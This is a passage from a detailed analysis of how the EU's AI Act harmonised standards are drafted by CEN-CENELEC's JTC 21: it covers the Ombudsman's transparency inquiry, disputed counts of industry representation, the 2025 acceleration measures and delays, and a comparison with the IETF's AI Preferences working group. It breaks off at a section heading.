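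The Commission relied on these rules when it answered the request for documents, saying that it could not release agendas and minutes because it did not hold them. This depends on a narrow sense of "hold". The Commission wrote in its January 2025 letter that the minutes are uploaded to the platform after every meeting, and disclosed in its February reply that five officials from the unit that supervises the AI Act can open JTC 21's folders there.

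The Commission argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only when it is cited, so the 2024 ruling does not cover drafts, minutes and agendas. It said it had to refuse to release these because doing so would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. It also rejected the rules for expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. In JTC 21, it argued, that requirement would exclude every company that provides AI systems, along with its engineers' knowledge. The Commission said that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN-CENELEC's business model before members' names and documents could be published.

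### Should the drafting be open?

The Commission has a better case than its wording suggests. Rules for advisers guard against hidden interests that would corrupt the advice, but they fit a standards committee badly because its members are there to negotiate between interests. Nobody has to comply with a draft, and everyone can read the full text and comment on it at the public enquiry. Drafting in the open could also encourage posturing. The law also protects individuals' names. In the Bavarian Lager case in 2010, the Court of Justice upheld the Commission's refusal to name people who had attended a meeting on beer imports and had not agreed to disclosure, because Bavarian Lager had not shown that it needed the names.

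But this defence does not answer all four demands. Corporate Europe Observatory wanted to know whom the experts work for, and declaring their employers would not exclude anyone from the committee. If JTC 21 is a negotiation between interests, outsiders have more reason to know which interests are present. The commercial argument is also stronger for some documents than for others. People might read a published near-final draft instead of buying the standard, but an agenda is hardly a substitute, and nobody buys standards to learn who employs the convenor. Where data protection is the obstacle, the committee could publish employers without personal names.

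The complainant's strongest point is that most of the choices have already been made by the time of the public enquiry. An applicant who receives the finished text learns what the committee decided, but not what it rejected or at whose request. EU courts have required openness during lawmaking before. In 2018 the General Court held in *De Capitani v Parliament* that Parliament could not refuse as a general rule to release working tables from its closed negotiations with member states. That case concerns elected lawmakers and documents that an EU institution plainly holds, so it supports the complainant only by analogy.

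In *Meroni* (1958) the Court of Justice held that European institutions may delegate clearly defined executive powers to private bodies, but not wide discretion. If AI standards settle how much risk to fundamental rights is acceptable, JTC 21 appears to have that kind of discretion. The Commission can answer that it reviews every standard and itself decides whether to cite it. But the more it relies on that control, the harder it is to argue that the drafting is a private matter. The Court has not yet tested harmonised standards against *Meroni*.

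### What the Ombudsman decided

By spring 2026 the inquiry had narrowed mainly to openness. In a letter of 30 April, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), the European Ombudsman, Anjinho, thanked the Commission for its answers and for documents it had obtained from the standards bodies. She was largely satisfied that the Commission's monitoring role was now clear. She pointed out that the 2024 ruling covered finished and approved standards, and that the court had taken no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants. The Commission was therefore right that the ruling does not require the release of drafting documents, but wrong if it took the ruling to mean that no public interest could ever require it. Anjinho asked for a meeting before 16 June to discuss the Commission's legal means of demanding more openness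 from the standards bodies and how it would handle requests for drafting documents.

The European Ombudsman, Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration, according to the summary in *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, that it meaningfully reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and that it is working to increase civil society's role. As evidence for the last finding, the Commission had told her that it pays the consumer organisation ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and the European Trade Union Confederation €366,000, for work on all kinds of standards.

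Anjinho nevertheless encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to get standards bodies to open up their procedures, and she made several suggestions for doing so. Her office announced the outcome two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Suggestions do not bind the Commission, and even a finding of maladministration would only have obliged it to send its views within three months.

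So none of the four demands became an obligation. The Commission's request for AI standards already requires CEN and CENELEC to report every six months, and the Commission could use a later request to ask them to publish their experts' affiliations. But a standards body may decline a request, and the Commission has little reason to risk a refusal while it is already waiting for late AI standards.

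The decision also came too late to affect the first AI standard, EN 18286. The public enquiry on the standard opened five weeks after the Ombudsman's inquiry began, and the standard appeared in the Official Journal six weeks before Anjinho closed the case.

### A fair balance of interests

The Ombudsman's finding of "no maladministration" concerns the Commission. She has no jurisdiction over CEN and CENELEC, which are private associations, and she did not certify that JTC 21 was balanced. It is hard to see how she could have. *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012) requires the standards bodies to encourage and facilitate "appropriate representation", but does not specify how many seats or votes would count as appropriate. The Commission told her that it held no official statistics on members' interests, and referred her to a questionnaire whose results are on the members' platform. That questionnaire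 and the complainant's count disagree about whether industry has a majority.

Judges have instead ruled on whether EU courts may interpret a standard, whether the Commission must monitor its development, and whether the public may read it. These rulings have improved outsiders' position. People can now read a cited standard for free, and the Commission can no longer disclaim responsibility for the process. But a committee of twenty vendors and one consumer expert could still meet all these requirements if the Commission monitored it closely and released the standard afterwards.

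The formal objection, the only way to challenge a standard's content directly, has the same limit, because it must argue that the standard does not entirely satisfy the legal requirements it is meant to cover. For example, one draft might give a provider 30 days to investigate a complaint that its hiring system discriminates, and another might give it 90. If the law requires only a working complaints procedure, both drafts comply, and neither the Commission's checklist nor a formal objection gives grounds for choosing between them. The choice may matter a great deal to applicants, and it depends on who was in the working group. Charities and trade unions also cannot lodge a formal objection themselves and would have to persuade a government or a parliamentary majority to do so.

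### The October 2026 proposal

The Commission had meanwhile proposed to replace the regulation itself. According to *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026), the reasons include uncertainty about the legal status of harmonised standards, problems with access to them, and a system that adapts poorly to software. Adach writes for OpenForum Europe, a group that promotes open technology. The group welcomed the proposal and expects it to benefit open-source organisations significantly.

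The 2024 ruling on free access lets people request a cited standard from the Commission, while the proposal would go further and make cited standards freely available. Sales of standards help to pay for the system. EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) carries a joint statement by three small-business organisations, including Small Business Standards, which convenes the working group that wrote EN 18286. They accept that free access will cost money but ask that it not be funded by cutting support for small firms' experts on committees. Such cuts would mean fewer people could afford to help write the rules, even though more could read them. CEN and CENELEC had presented their own views on access and their future role to member states' officials a year earlier, in the Council of the EU's *CEN-CENELEC role in the ESS after the Revision of 1025/2012* (2025).

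The proposal adds transparency and participation requirements for the standards bodies. The small-business organisations say that it broadly keeps the current framework for including stakeholders, but they worry that one phrase would limit small firms' representatives to standards that the Commission has requested in support of EU laws. International standards would then fall outside their role, although many European standards begin as ISO or IEC texts. An organisation that joins only at the European stage may find most of the wording already written.

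The proposal would also let the Commission turn to new "designated" standards organisations besides CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, and would create a Chief Standardisation Officer and a centre of excellence. New organisations could bring in software communities that never joined national institutes. The small-business organisations fear fragmentation, because a firm that can spare only two employees cannot follow five bodies. They have the same worry about the Commission's common specifications, and want it to use them only as a last resort. Orgalim, a federation of technology manufacturers, sees a choice between lawmakers' need for legal certainty and everyone else's need for good standards within a reasonable time, and considers both needs equally legitimate.

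The proposal would allow the Official Journal to cite technical specifications, a lighter kind of document than a full European standard. This part of the proposal would do the most for speed, but it may also be the most harmful to outsiders. Davide Galli, president of the association SMEunited, one of the three organisations, hopes that it would give small firms the presumption of conformity sooner. But under CEN's present rules, a technical specification does not have to go through a public enquiry. Unless the new regulation adds one, people outside the committee would lose the only stage at which they can now read a full draft and object to it before it takes legal effect.

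## Who sits on the committees: counts and interviews

CEN and CENELEC publish no list of JTC 21's experts, so outsiders can't look up how many work for companies. The two existing counts disagree. *Bias baked in*, published in January 2025 by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, reported that most of the experts came from industry, and it led to the group's complaint to the Ombudsman. JTC 21 ran its own questionnaire in March 2025, and according to the Commission's summary of it, most of the experts came from outside industry.

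### A membership list built from LinkedIn

Corporate Europe Observatory's researchers searched LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21" and collected people whose profiles claimed a role in the committee. They added people whom other members' posts clearly described as involved, and a few more from speaker profiles for talks and conferences, for a total of 143 names. Several people they asked thought the list looked accurate, but the researchers could not confirm every membership.

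| Group | People | Share of the 143 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together account for 78 people on the list, or 55%, and the claim of an industry majority depends on counting both groups. More than half of the company experts worked for European firms, most of which had only one person on the list. Nearly a quarter worked for American firms. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four current employees each.

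The Commission told the group that more than 200 experts were involved, so the list misses at least 57 people. If the total was exactly 200, a majority would be 101. The researchers found 78 experts from companies or consultancies, so at least 23 of the 57 missing experts (40%) would also have to come from companies or consultancies to make a majority. That is quite likely, but it cannot be confirmed from the LinkedIn search.

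Corporate Europe Observatory's list may contain too many consultants, because a consultant who sells advice on AI standards gains more from mentioning JTC 21 on a profile than a civil servant does. Without the consultants, industry would not have a majority. The organisation saw no reason to think that some kinds of member advertise their role more than others.

### The committee's own questionnaire

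The questionnaire came from JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness. The European Commission told the Ombudsman that the task group began in January 2023, on the initiative of Small Business Standards and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC). CEN-CENELEC's *First edition of the AI standardization ‘Inclusiveness’ Newsletter* presents it as a response to the Commission's request for AI standards, which requires the committee to bring in all relevant interests, but that request dates from May 2023. A union representative has chaired the task group from the start, and the consumer organisation ANEC now provides a co-chair. Some civil society groups, a few industry representatives and Commission officials attend its monthly meetings.

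On 14 March 2025 the task group began asking experts about their nationality, their gender and the interest they represent. According to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), it also asked about their experience of standards work, the time they give to it, and how well they know the AI Act and fundamental rights. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said the results show that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of JTC 21's experts. The Commission did not give percentages or the number of responses, and it did not define "independents".

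The survey figures are on the members' platform. In September 2025 ETUC reported that the results had gone out internally in August and promised a summary in the next newsletter. The November issue contained no summary. The December issue listed the survey's topics and mentioned proposals to make the committee more inclusive, but gave no figures. CEN-CENELEC's rules on working documents may explain why the figures were not published, but a table of percentages would not identify anybody.

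The Commission itself had given a different answer in January 2025, when it wrote to Corporate Europe Observatory that "the industry still represents the majority of participants". Some experts may have joined or left by March, but it is hard to believe that enough did so in two months to explain the change.

### How both counts can be right

Most of the disagreement could come from how consultants are classified. A committee of twenty might have nine company employees, four consultants, and seven people from universities, public authorities and charities. Industry has thirteen of the twenty members (65%) if the consultants count as industry, but nine (45%) if they count as independents, in which case the Commission's sentence is true of this committee.

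Not counting the 24 consultants as industry also changes the result for the 143 names from LinkedIn. Industry is left with 54 company employees, or 38% of the names, and everyone else makes up 62%. Corporate Europe Observatory's own data would then support the Commission's claim.

How a consultant should be classified depends on who pays them. Deloitte and Ernst & Young each have several people on the list, and sources told the researchers that large corporations pay consultants to speak for them on national committees in countries where the corporations have no office. But it would be unfair to count a self-employed auditor as a spokesperson for Microsoft if she joined at her own expense to keep up with the field. Because consultants do not have to disclose their clients, anyone counting them has to guess whom they represent.

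Small firms are also hard to classify. ETUC's December newsletter lists Small Business Standards among the civil society organisations at a JTC 21 meeting, alongside groups for consumers and children's rights. Small firms lack the power of large ones, but many sell AI systems, and a small vendor may want the same answer as a large one on questions such as how much testing a provider must do.

Differences in who answered the questionnaire could also skew the results. Suppose a committee has 200 experts, 110 of them from industry. If 40% of the industry experts respond, and 60% of the others do because they care more about a survey on inclusiveness, the task group receives 44 answers from industry and 54 from everyone else. A committee that is 55% industry then appears to be 55% non-industry. As a partial check, the task group planned to compare the answers with attendance records from JTC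 21's plenary meetings (ETUC, 2025).

Counting members also gives the same weight to someone who reads the occasional email as to someone who drafts clauses every week. Suppose that in the imaginary committee of twenty, the company employees and consultants each work eight hours a week on the standard because it is part of their job, and everyone else works two.

| | Company employees | Consultants | Everyone else |
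|---|---|---|---|
| People | 9 (45%) | 4 (20%) | 7 (35%) |
| Hours a week | 72 (61%) | 32 (27%) | 14 (12%) |

Company employees account for most of the hours, however the consultants are classed. The hours here are invented, but the questionnaire asked JTC 21's experts how much time they spend, so the task group could probably publish this table with real figures.

### The national committees behind the votes

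Neither count covers the national committees on AI, which decide how each institute votes. A few institutes publish the names of their committee's members, and these lists are better evidence than LinkedIn profiles. Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry makes up more than half of the French committee, academics and researchers 18%, and civil society 4%. In the British committee, which still takes part in European standards work after Brexit, over half of the 89 members come from industry and two from civil society. Thirty of the 52 listed Dutch members are from industry, and the list includes more branches of Philips than civil society organisations.

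This matters more than the balance in JTC 21's working groups, because a consumer expert who persuades a working group can still lose when the institutes vote. It is also harder to fix from Brussels. The European Commission's *NSBs peer-review (including SMEs and civil society inclusiveness)* (2024) reports fourteen member states' answers on whether they had an office or contact person to help small firms, societal groups or academics take part in national standards work of any kind. Eight had none, and four had one for all of these groups.

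Long membership lists also hide how few people do the work. An official active in one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people follow its work and at most five do any writing. Microsoft employees regularly head at least three national delegations. A head of delegation has to present the position that the national committee agreed, but has some discretion over tone and timing. "You can abstain in a way that gets everyone else to object," one JTC 21 expert said.

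Comparable figures for SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, do not exist, so the campaign group used a 2004 study of ISO as a whole. In that study, industry and consultants made up half of the participants and non-governmental organisations 3%, but it is too old and too general to be of much use on AI. People who work in both committees told the group that SC 42 is far less diverse than JTC 21. In January 2025 a Huawei vice-president chaired it, and employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and Nvidia led some of its working groups.

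### What a seat costs and what public-interest groups receive

An expert usually pays for travel and hotels, on top of the fee that the employer pays to the national institute. JTC 21 has held full meetings in Dublin, Bath, Turin, Stavanger and Copenhagen. The Stavanger meeting in May 2025 also allowed online attendance, ETUC reported. Attending online reduces travel costs but not the time the work takes. Natalia Giorgi, who represents ETUC in standards work, said that consolidating all the feedback while taking part in meetings is a full-time job. An expert from another non-profit waited nine months for access to the documents.

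Four organisations are recognised under Annex III of the EU's regulation on standardisation. This entitles them to take part and to receive EU money, but they have no vote. The Commission told the Ombudsman the size of their average yearly grants.

| Organisation | Represents | Average EU grant a year | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Small firms | €1.65 million | Convenes the working group on operational aspects |
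| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Experts in all working groups; co-chairs the inclusiveness task group |
| ECOS | The environment | €833,000 | Follows the work without much part in technical debate |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Chairs the inclusiveness task group |

AI is only a small part of what the grants cover. ISO's *European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC)* lists twelve ISO committees with which ETUC has liaison status, on subjects from machinery safety to ageing societies. If an expert costs €90,000 a year in salary and travel, ETUC's grant pays for four people to follow all twelve as well as the European committees. The Commission's evaluation of the regulation found that EU funding mostly offsets what these organisations spend. That may well be true, but an organisation can break even while attending only a few of the meetings it needs to.

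Leadership posts give organisations more influence than their lack of a vote suggests. Small Business Standards convenes the group responsible for EN 18286 and the standards on risk management and conformity assessment. The convenor judges whether there is consensus, so one person in that post can have more influence than several ordinary members. No organisation representing workers, consumers or the environment convenes a working group that drafts the main standards. The inclusiveness task group can propose better procedures and recruit experts, but it does not write the requirements that AI providers will follow.

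Some groups without a vote have gained a way to influence decisions through national delegations and committees. SaferAI, a non-profit, attended the Copenhagen meeting in November 2025 as part of its national delegation, which gives it a say in how an institute votes. ANEC used money from the European AI & Society Fund to set up a task force of nine consumer professionals from eight countries and train them to work in their national committees. This is a sensible use of a small budget, but nine people are few compared with the industry members of the French, British and Dutch committees alone.

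Taking part is harder at the international level, where many European standards begin. Annex III status does not automatically give an organisation access to ISO and IEC. ETUC has liaison status with SC 42, but none of the contributors to the inclusiveness newsletter could attend the committee's October 2025 meeting in Sydney in person, so ETUC had to report on it from the meeting documents.

### What members told interviewers

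For *Inclusive AI governance* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, interviewed members of JTC 21's working groups and other people with experience of standards work. It also held workshops and polls with civil society groups, including some that had never taken part in standards work. Most of the experts said that civil society was shut out by the time required, the opacity and complexity of the process, and the dominance of industry voices. The institute named the small number of participants as a major limitation of the study. It had trouble finding interviewees because the names of JTC 21's experts are generally not public.

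Few participants in the civil society workshop felt confident enough to contribute, because they were unfamiliar with European standards work and with AI. Free committee seats would not have helped them much. The institute recommended grants for more individuals and a central hub to support civil society groups, but it doubted that wider participation alone would supply the political and legal guidance that the law's vague requirements need.

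The study dates from March 2023, before the AI Act became law. The inclusiveness task group, then two months old, now publishes a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. In April 2025 it co-hosted a workshop where the editors of the risk management standard explained their draft to invited civil society groups from around the world.

Later interviews show that the difficulty has lasted. *From trustworthy AI to technical standards* (Gornet, 2025), a doctoral thesis, combines fieldwork in CEN-CENELEC with interviews of JTC 21 experts. Experts from large companies tend to work in teams because their employers can pay for it. Academics and people from civil society were often frustrated because they struggled to find the time and money for the work. A team can divide the working groups among its members, while a lone academic has to choose one.

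Gornet found that the AI Act's emphasis on ethics and fundamental rights confused many of the companies' technical specialists, who were also under pressure to deliver good standards on time. Gornet also warned that the main standard on trustworthiness risked largely repeating existing ethical and legal requirements. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that the strain was widespread enough for JTC 21 to issue a health and safety paper with tips on managing stress from heavy workloads.

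The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed over ten people active in European AI standards. One expert recalled people from seven countries raising their hands to make very similar points, which looked like consensus until "you realise they all have the same line manager". Camille Dornier, who had followed JTC 21 for the consumer organisation BEUC, described much the same thing. Many of the group's sources are anonymous, so nobody can say how often this happens. It would also be hard to notice, because the members' platform does not show who employs each expert.

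Interviews with committee members reach only people who joined and stayed, so they may understate the barriers to taking part. Interviewing more members would not fix this, because the sample would still leave out the charity that gave up after reading about the fees and the expert who left after waiting months for documents.

### Voice and influence

A headcount is decent evidence about voice, meaning who is present to raise a point. Even by the count most favorable to industry, the LinkedIn list contains thirteen civil society experts and fifty-four company employees, and the national lists are more lopsided. If nobody in a working group thinks about how a rejected applicant would complain, the draft may not mention it.

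A count of seats is weak evidence of whose wording ends up in the standard. According to an expert who sat on both committees, large American companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 as its quality management standard. They had the staff, the experience and an existing text to offer, but JTC 21 developed EN 18286 instead. The Commission's view that the international standard did not fit the AI Act probably mattered more than how many seats anyone had.

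People who would not appear in a count of JTC 21's members can also influence its standards. Corporate Europe Observatory found that more than a third of the standards then under development in JTC 21 closely resembled ISO/IEC texts. It could identify the editors of seven of those ISO/IEC texts, and six of them worked for companies. An editor who settled a definition at ISO can shape the European draft without attending a European meeting. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC's technical board asked JTC 21 to have small groups of already active experts finish six of its most delayed drafts, so the full committee's membership is an even weaker guide to who chose the wording of those standards.

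To measure influence, a researcher would have to track what happens to each proposal. The committee draft of EN 18286 received more than 1,100 comments in 2025. A record of who made each comment and whether the working group accepted it would show whether consumer groups succeed as often as companies do. Success rates could still mislead, because a group that expects to lose may ask only for small changes and so succeed often. CEN and CENELEC keep working documents confidential, so for now only insiders could do this research.

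## Two standards committees at work: the EU's AI committee and the internet's AI preferences group

To see how a committee handles a deadline it is about to miss, or an objection that nobody will drop, one needs records of what it did, not just a list of its members. JTC 21 publishes few records, but official statements, the trade unions' newsletter and standards catalogues contain enough dates to follow its work from the Commission's request to the Official Journal. The IETF, the internet standards body, keeps almost everything in a public archive. Since January 2025, one of its working groups has been trying to agree on a way for website owners to tell AI companies how they may use a page.

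The dates only partly support the simple account that JTC 21 closed part of its drafting to go faster while the IETF group stayed open and got stuck.

### Why the AI Act standards were late

The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act appeared in the Official Journal, and set a deadline of April 2025. JTC 21 missed that deadline. In June 2025 the Commission updated its request and extended the deadline to August. The European Parliament's research service records that JTC 21 missed that one too.

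The August deadline looks unrealistic given what the Commission already knew. It can hire outside consultants to assess standards for other laws, but for AI it used its own staff and did not wait for finished texts. In February 2025, a dozen officials from its digital department and in-house science service reviewed every draft, using the checklist that consultants would have used. According to the Commission's reply to the Ombudsman, the main problems besides the level of detail in the requirements were the standards' structure and scope and how they related to one another. A working group can tighten vague wording in a few weeks, but if it is still unclear which standard covers what, a change in one draft can require changes to another.

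The demand for detail also pushes the committee towards choices that are not technical. A clause requiring providers to test a hiring system "with suitable data" adds almost nothing to the Act. A regulator could check compliance with a clause that sets a minimum number of test applicants from each group and a maximum gap between their rejection rates, but somebody has to pick that gap. Under the Commission's checklist, drafters may not make arbitrary choices and should avoid interpreting the law. A committee can meet both requirements when setting the strength of a steel beam, but it is hard to see how it could when setting a gap in rejection rates, because any number implies a view of how much unequal treatment the Act tolerates.

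Officials ruled out ISO/IEC 42001 for the quality management duty in Article 17 of the Act partly because of what the standard means by risk. ISO management standards usually define risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, meaning the organisation's objectives. The Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity. If a hiring system rejects qualified deaf applicants twice as often as others and no one ever finds out, the applicants have suffered the harm that the Act is about, but the company may have met all its objectives. ISO/IEC 42001 does ask organisations to assess effects on people, so the two differ in emphasis, but a regulator who has to enforce Article 17 has good reason to care about that difference.

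JTC 21 is still considering the international text. ETUC's December 2025 newsletter reported a separate public enquiry on adopting it as a European standard, alongside the purpose-built EN 18286. If it is adopted, a company could follow both, but only EN 18286 would help it comply with Article 17.

In November 2025, Commission representatives told JTC 21's full meeting in Copenhagen that the delays came largely from a shortage of technical expertise. About 200 people had registered for the meeting. The same newsletter carried a request for more contributions to the draft on datasets. Both facts fit the complaint that many people follow the work but few write the standards. However, the officials' findings from February suggest that the standards also suffered from unclear boundaries, which more engineers would not have fixed.

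### The October 2025 measures

ETUC reported that on 30 September 2025 the technical board of CEN and CENELEC postponed any new project without a direct link to the Commission's request, a pause tied to the public enquiry on the requested standards. The board conceded that the market wanted some of the postponed work. Then, at a joint meeting on 14–16 October, the boards adopted a package meant to make the main standards available by the last quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* sets out the changes.

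| Step | Normal route | October 2025 package |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing a draft | The working group keeps going until it has consensus | A small group of already active experts finishes six of the most delayed drafts, and the working groups receive them for information and final comments |
| Public enquiry | Anyone may comment, institutes vote, and the committee deals with the comments before the final text | Anyone may comment and institutes vote, but after a positive vote the comments wait for the next version |
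| Formal vote | Institutes vote on the final text | No vote if the enquiry was positive |

For outsiders, the change to the enquiry matters most. Normally, a charity that spots a flaw can hope for a corrected text before anyone relies on the standard. Under the package, if enough institutes vote yes, the flawed clause goes into the published standard, which the Official Journal may then cite. The charity's comment goes to the people preparing a revision.

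The Commission made a change with a similar effect. Its representatives confirmed in Copenhagen that they would assess every requested standard before the public enquiry. This helps the drafters, who no longer risk a rejection after years of work. But the public then receives a text that officials have already examined, and neither the officials nor the committee will be eager to reopen it.

MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025) reported on 23 October that several key people involved had already voiced opposition, but did not name them or give their grounds. The rules suggest possible grounds. An expert outside the small group can normally hold up a draft by sustaining a substantial objection in the working group, but has much less power when limited to "final comments" on a finished text. Picking people who are already active also favours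 those whose employers pay for their time, and in JTC 21 those employers are often large companies.

CEN and CENELEC defended the package as exceptional and temporary. They said they had consulted their institutional partners and the four organisations representing small firms, consumers, the environment and workers. They also said that the small group would only consolidate texts, the working groups would still see each draft, and the enquiry would stay open to everyone. They called JTC 21's participation the widest ever in European AI standardisation, though no comparable European committee on AI came before it.

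A better defence than the official one is that a rule letting sustained opposition hold up a draft favours anyone who would rather have no standard. Suppose a vendor expects the new duties to cost it €500,000 a year, and an expert can delay the standards for a year by raising one new objection a month. If the law waits for the standards, those twelve objections would save it €500,000, whether or not they have merit. No public evidence shows that anyone in JTC 21 did this. Still, by December 2025 the risk management draft had attracted more than 400 requests to reconsider earlier decisions, and a chair cannot reliably tell whether an expert is stubborn or deliberately causing delay. Cutting off debate at some point protects the people the law is meant to protect. The weakness of the October package is that it restricts public comments as well as experts' objections, although the public had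 not caused the delay.

### What became of the drafts

In November 2025, JTC 21 presented a new calendar with strict time limits for resolving comments. The table compares the position ETUC reported that December with the later record.

| Subject | December 2025 | Later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management (EN 18286) | At public enquiry until 22 January | Approved in June, in the Official Journal in October |
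| Risk management (prEN 18228) | Draft due by mid-December | Enquiry draft dated May; German comment period from September to November |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | Enquiry due on 23 January | Still in development in October |
| Accuracy and robustness | Enquiry due on 11 February | Still in development in October |
| Conformity assessment | Enquiry due by February | Still in development in October |
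| Cybersecurity | Complete redraft after the Commission found faults | Still in development in October |
| Datasets and bias | Working drafts due around the new year | Still in development in October |

EN 18286 did best, and the October package contributed little to that. The boards announced the standard's enquiry in the same statement as the measures, so its working group had finished the draft by then. The standard also seems to have avoided the shortened final stage. The catalogue entry in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) records that a formal approval vote closed on 11 June 2026, almost five months after the enquiry ended, which would have left time to deal with comments. The entry doesn't give the tally, so outsiders can't tell how wide the margin was.

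Most of the other standards depend on the one for risk management, which progressed more slowly. The draft sent to national members for enquiry, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), is dated May 2026, five months after the target for finishing it. The German institute's public enquiry ran from 11 September to 11 November 2026, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). If the national institutes approve the standard and the boards skip the formal vote, it could still be published well before the duties apply, but it will not be published by the end of 2026 unless the last steps go unusually fast.

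Meanwhile JTC 21 finished a standard that the Commission had not requested, EN 18274, on the competence of professional AI ethicists. A list from the Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité shows it and EN 18286 as the two home-grown European Standards among the committee's major publications. The list also shows 18 published documents and 35 in development. The completion of EN 18274 is limited evidence, because a standard on ethicists' training is easier to write than one on bias, but it illustrates why the board stopped accepting extra projects.

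### Parliament and governments moved the deadline

Most duties for high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026. When the standards were not ready, the Commission proposed in November 2025 to link the start of the duties to the availability of standards and other support. ETUC summarized the proposal as requiring providers to apply the rules only once these were in place. A delay in a private committee would then have automatically delayed the law, giving the experts who wrote the standards some control over when their own employers had to comply.

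The amendment that Parliament and the member states' governments adopted in 2026 sets fixed dates instead. Duties for systems in listed areas such as hiring now begin on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. Duties for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety laws begin on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Fixed dates are better for legitimacy than the automatic link, because elected politicians took responsibility for the delay and would have to vote again to extend it. But they don't help an applicant whom a hiring system wrongly rejects in early 2027, when the Act's high-risk duties would already have applied under the original schedule.

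Some critics of the postponement don't support the standards either. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and calls the amendment more cosmetic than real, since lawmakers delayed the demands without changing them. If she is right, faster committees would only have brought the excessive demands into force sooner. Her complaint is with the legislature, though, and a committee can't lighten duties that the Act imposes.

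The Commission's pressure on JTC 21 raises a different worry, that it could damage the integrity and legitimacy of European standardisation as a whole. Hennessy and Mügge give this warning in *European standardization in flux*, a study of how the EU keeps control of rule-making it has delegated, based on documents, public events and ten interviews. They find that the EU has, by its own admission, intervened in AI standards in exceptional ways. Its officials took an active part in working group discussions, especially on difficult questions of fundamental rights. Most interviewees would speak only off the record, so readers have to trust the researchers' handling of much of the evidence.

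The Commission gave the Ombudsman a milder account, in which officials explain the law and stay out of the drafting. Even on the stronger account, the intervention doesn't obviously make the standards less legitimate. Pressure from officials weakens the committee's right to make rules if that right comes from the experts' own consensus. But if it comes from a public mandate, as Estlund's argument implies, officials should press hardest on questions about fundamental rights. The problem is that they intervene in meetings without public minutes, so voters cannot tell whether to blame the Commission or a vendor for a clause.

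### An open group for a disputed signal

Many websites use a text file called robots.txt to tell crawlers, the programs that copy pages for search engines and other services, which pages they may not visit. The file has no standard way to specify how crawlers may use the pages they copy. A newspaper that wants to appear in search results but not in chatbots' training data has to find the name of each AI company's crawler and block it.

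The IETF's AI Preferences working group is trying to fill that gap. *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026) traces part of the impetus to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary code that model developers can sign to show compliance with the AI Act. Signatories promise to respect preferences that websites express in machine-readable form. *Divergent Mechanisms Elusive Vocabularies* (2026), by Open Future, an organisation that works on open access to digital resources, adds that many people expected the code to build on the IETF's standard. The design of a file format could therefore determine which publishers can keep their work out of a model.

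The group has to write two documents. One is a vocabulary that defines the uses a site can allow or refuse, and the other specifies how to attach these preferences to a page or a site. Neither would force anyone to comply. *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, the group's draft edited by Keller and Thomson (2026), states that whoever receives a preference may choose whether to follow it.

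Anyone can join by subscribing to the group's mailing list, which is free and doesn't require approval from a national institute. People take part as individuals, even when a company pays them. The list's archive, the minutes and every version of the drafts are public. Decisions made at meetings count only after people on the mailing list have had a chance to confirm them, so someone who cannot fly to Toronto or Zurich can still object.

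### Rough consensus and how to appeal against it

IETF groups have no fixed membership, so either side could win a vote by signing up more people. The groups decide by "rough consensus" instead, and the chairs judge whether it exists. The IETF's rules for working groups, which date from 1998, say that 51% of a group is not enough and 99% is more than enough. They also warn chairs against mistaking loud or persistent voices for the dominant view. Later IETF guidance stresses that a group must understand and answer an objection, but need not satisfy the person who raised it.

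Suppose sixty people want a new category and three object that it would stop tools that read pages aloud to blind users. If nobody has replied to the objection, the group doesn't have rough consensus, despite the large majority. If others have shown that the category wouldn't affect such tools, and the three still object, the chairs may declare rough consensus anyway. Likewise, a hundred emails making the same objection count as one objection. This should weaken a tactic that a JTC 21 expert described, in which colleagues from several countries all make the same point.

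Rough consensus and CEN's definition of consensus both allow a decision despite continued dissent and depend on a chair's judgement. The main difference is that at the IETF everybody can read the dissent and check whether anyone answered it.

A participant who thinks the chairs got it wrong can appeal first to the chairs, then to the area director who supervises the group, then to the Internet Engineering Steering Group, which consists of all the area directors, and then to the Internet Architecture Board. The board of the Internet Society, a separate non-profit, hears only complaints that the rules themselves were inadequate. The participant must normally begin within two months of the disputed decision. The system is generous by the standards of technical bodies, because an individual can use it without the backing of a government or an institute. Yet the people who hear the appeals come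 from the same community of engineers, so a publisher who believes that the whole community undervalues journalism would not get a very different hearing at the top.

### Two years of argument over "AI use"

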